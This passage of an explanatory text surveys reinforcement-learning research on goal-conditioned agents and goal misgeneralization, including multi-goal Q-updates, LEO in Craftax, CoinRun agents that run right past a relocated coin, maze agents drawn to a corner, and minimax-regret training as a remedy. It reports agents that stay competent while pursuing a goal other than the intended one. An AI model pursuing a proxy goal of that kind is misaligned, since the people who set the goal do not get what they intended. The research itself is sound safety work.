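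Reinforcement learning can increase overlap without new experience, by evaluating the same movement under many goals. A common way to do so uses Q_g(s,a), an estimate of the total future reward for taking action a in state s when the goal is g. After a transition from s to s′, the program updates the estimate:

Q_g(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_g(s,a) + α [r_g(s,a) + γ max_b Q_g(s′,b)]

Here α is the step size, r_g is the reward for goal g, γ reduces the value of later rewards, and b ranges over the possible next actions. As with reward relabelling, the update is valid for every goal whose reward function is known.

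*Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (Veeriah, Oh and Singh, 2018) applied this idea to a network that receives the current image and an image of the goal. The simulated world had two rooms, a door with switches, and a block that the agent could push. Any of its 5,728 possible images could be a goal. At every step, the program updated the network on 32 stored transitions and 16 randomly chosen goals. The agent eventually reached about 60% of the goals that were kept out of training.

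A comparison agent had the same network and the same number of updates, but each update used only the goal the agent was pursuing. It reached none of the new goals, but it also learned very few of its training goals, so its failure doesn't show that it ignored the goal image. The comparison does show the benefit of combining each transition with many goals, because both agents chose from the same kinds of goal.

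More goals can also make learning harder. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. The paper defines 512 goals, such as collecting one piece of wood or standing next to a skeleton. The program chooses goals at random, so the world an agent starts in doesn't reveal its goal.

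They trained agents on random subsets of these goals for a billion steps. For PPO, a standard method that learns only about the current goal, average success fell steadily as the subsets grew. Their method, LEO, updates its estimates for all goals after every transition, and its success levelled off above about 150 goals. Task memorization is therefore a less likely cause of PPO's decline than spreading the same training over more goals.

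Larger sets of goals helped the agent learn to make a stone pickaxe, a goal of medium difficulty. Matthews and colleagues suggest that pursuing other goals led the agent to places and materials it needed. So additional goals reduce the practice for each one but can improve exploration.

Unusually, LEO's network receives only the state and outputs a separate set of action values for every goal, and the current goal determines which set the agent uses. The network therefore has no goal input to ignore, but it also has no output for a goal that isn't on its list. The tests that varied the number of goals used only goals from training, so they don't show whether training on more goals helps with new ones.

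### A coin that is always in the same place

Agents can also learn the wrong goal when they have only one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that merely gets stuck or moves at random has a failure of capability instead.

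The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right.

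The coin had always stood next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. In a further test, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The agent had trained on 100,000 levels, which were varied enough to teach it to handle new obstacles. But even that many levels didn't teach it to look for the coin, because the coin's position wasn't randomized. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably, and more randomization helped further.

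A little variation was less effective in a maze. The reward was a piece of cheese, at first always in the upper right corner. The researchers then placed it at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Cheese slightly outside the corner puts an agent that goes to the corner first at little disadvantage, unlike a coin at a random place in the level.

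### How rare the informative levels can be

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse how many distinguishing levels training needs. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended one. If a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal in every level loses at most α in reward per level on average.

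In practice, training stops within some tolerance ε of the best possible policy. If α is at most ε, a policy with the wrong goal can be close enough to count as a success. For example, if distinguishing levels appear 1% of the time (α = 0.01) and the tolerance is 2% (ε = 0.02), the average reward doesn't rule that policy out. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends on the network and the training method.

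Their remedy is to train for the worst case. The regret in a level is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets. Minimax regret training looks for the policy π whose largest regret over all levels θ is smallest:

min_π max_θ [V*(θ) − V(π,θ)]

A policy's regret in a level is V* − V, where V is its expected total reward and V* is the best possible value. If the agent can see the whole level, an ideal policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of this ideal has a regret of at most ε in every level, however rare that level was in the original training data. This guarantee holds only if training can find or create the levels that distinguish the goals, and if the reward is correct in those levels.

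Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small maze games. In one game the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests but rewarded only opening chests, and most of its training levels had many chests and few keys. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and chest games and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

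The regret-based methods estimate the agent's regret in each level, keep the levels with the highest estimates and train on them more often. In the corner game, all of them learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also makes small changes to stored levels. When it had a program that calculated the best achievable reward exactly, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

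Without that program, the same method had to estimate the best achievable reward from the agent's past results, and it did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the method underestimated how much the agent could improve. When the training data contained no distinguishing levels, the method could succeed only if its changes could create some, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

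### Goals learned one after another

Training an agent on several goals in sequence varies the goal over time, but doesn't necessarily make the agent choose between goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. When the training maze had no distracting object, training didn't determine which object an agent should prefer when two were present.

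Each agent chose between the objects in all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes absent from training. The choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second. Agents whose goals had included more distinct features pursued more kinds of object.

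When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and the new one less. The researchers' mathematical model explains this by assuming that training raises the value of the current goal only up to a fixed level. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value, all values start at 0, and training stops when the sum reaches 1:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
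|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After the first stage, a red diamond already has a value of 0.5, which leaves half the usual amount to learn. Red gains half of that, so the diamond shape ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.5. Similarly, memorized answers leave little error from which to learn to use the context. In the full model, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one can change the value of another.

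The full model predicted the agents' choices much better than a version that included only the last goal, but only slightly better than one that included both goals and left out their order. The set of goals therefore mattered more than their order in these experiments, although the order had clear effects when the goals shared a feature. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent with only one random seed.

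### Learning the wrong goal and ignoring a goal input

The agents in CoinRun and the maze games see an image of the level but receive no separate goal input, and the intended goal never changes. The levels are not mutually exclusive, because one function of the image, such as "go to the coin", is right in all of them. Randomizing the coin's position separates two features of the query input that had always occurred together, the coin and the right end of the level, but the levels are still not mutually exclusive.

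An agent will learn to use a goal input only if the goal changes while the scene stays the same. Suppose every level contains a coin and a gem, and an instruction names one of them. If the instruction always names the coin, moving the coin around can teach the agent to find coins, but not to follow instructions. If the instruction varies between levels but never within a level, the agent can still memorize which object to collect in each one.

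The two failures can also occur together, as when OpenVLA-OFT ignored a new instruction and skilfully completed the familiar task. The instruction shortcut in the π models is closer to the maze agent's error, because it links an object's name to a place, much as the agent linked its reward to a corner.

Minimax regret training could in principle address both failures if the training program could choose combinations of scene and goal as well as the layout of the scene. It would then look for the combinations in which the agent does worst, including those missing from the original data. This requires an environment where the agent can try these combinations, and a reward that is correct for every goal. A fixed set of robot recordings provides neither, so someone has to add the missing combinations, as Xing and colleagues did with generated images.
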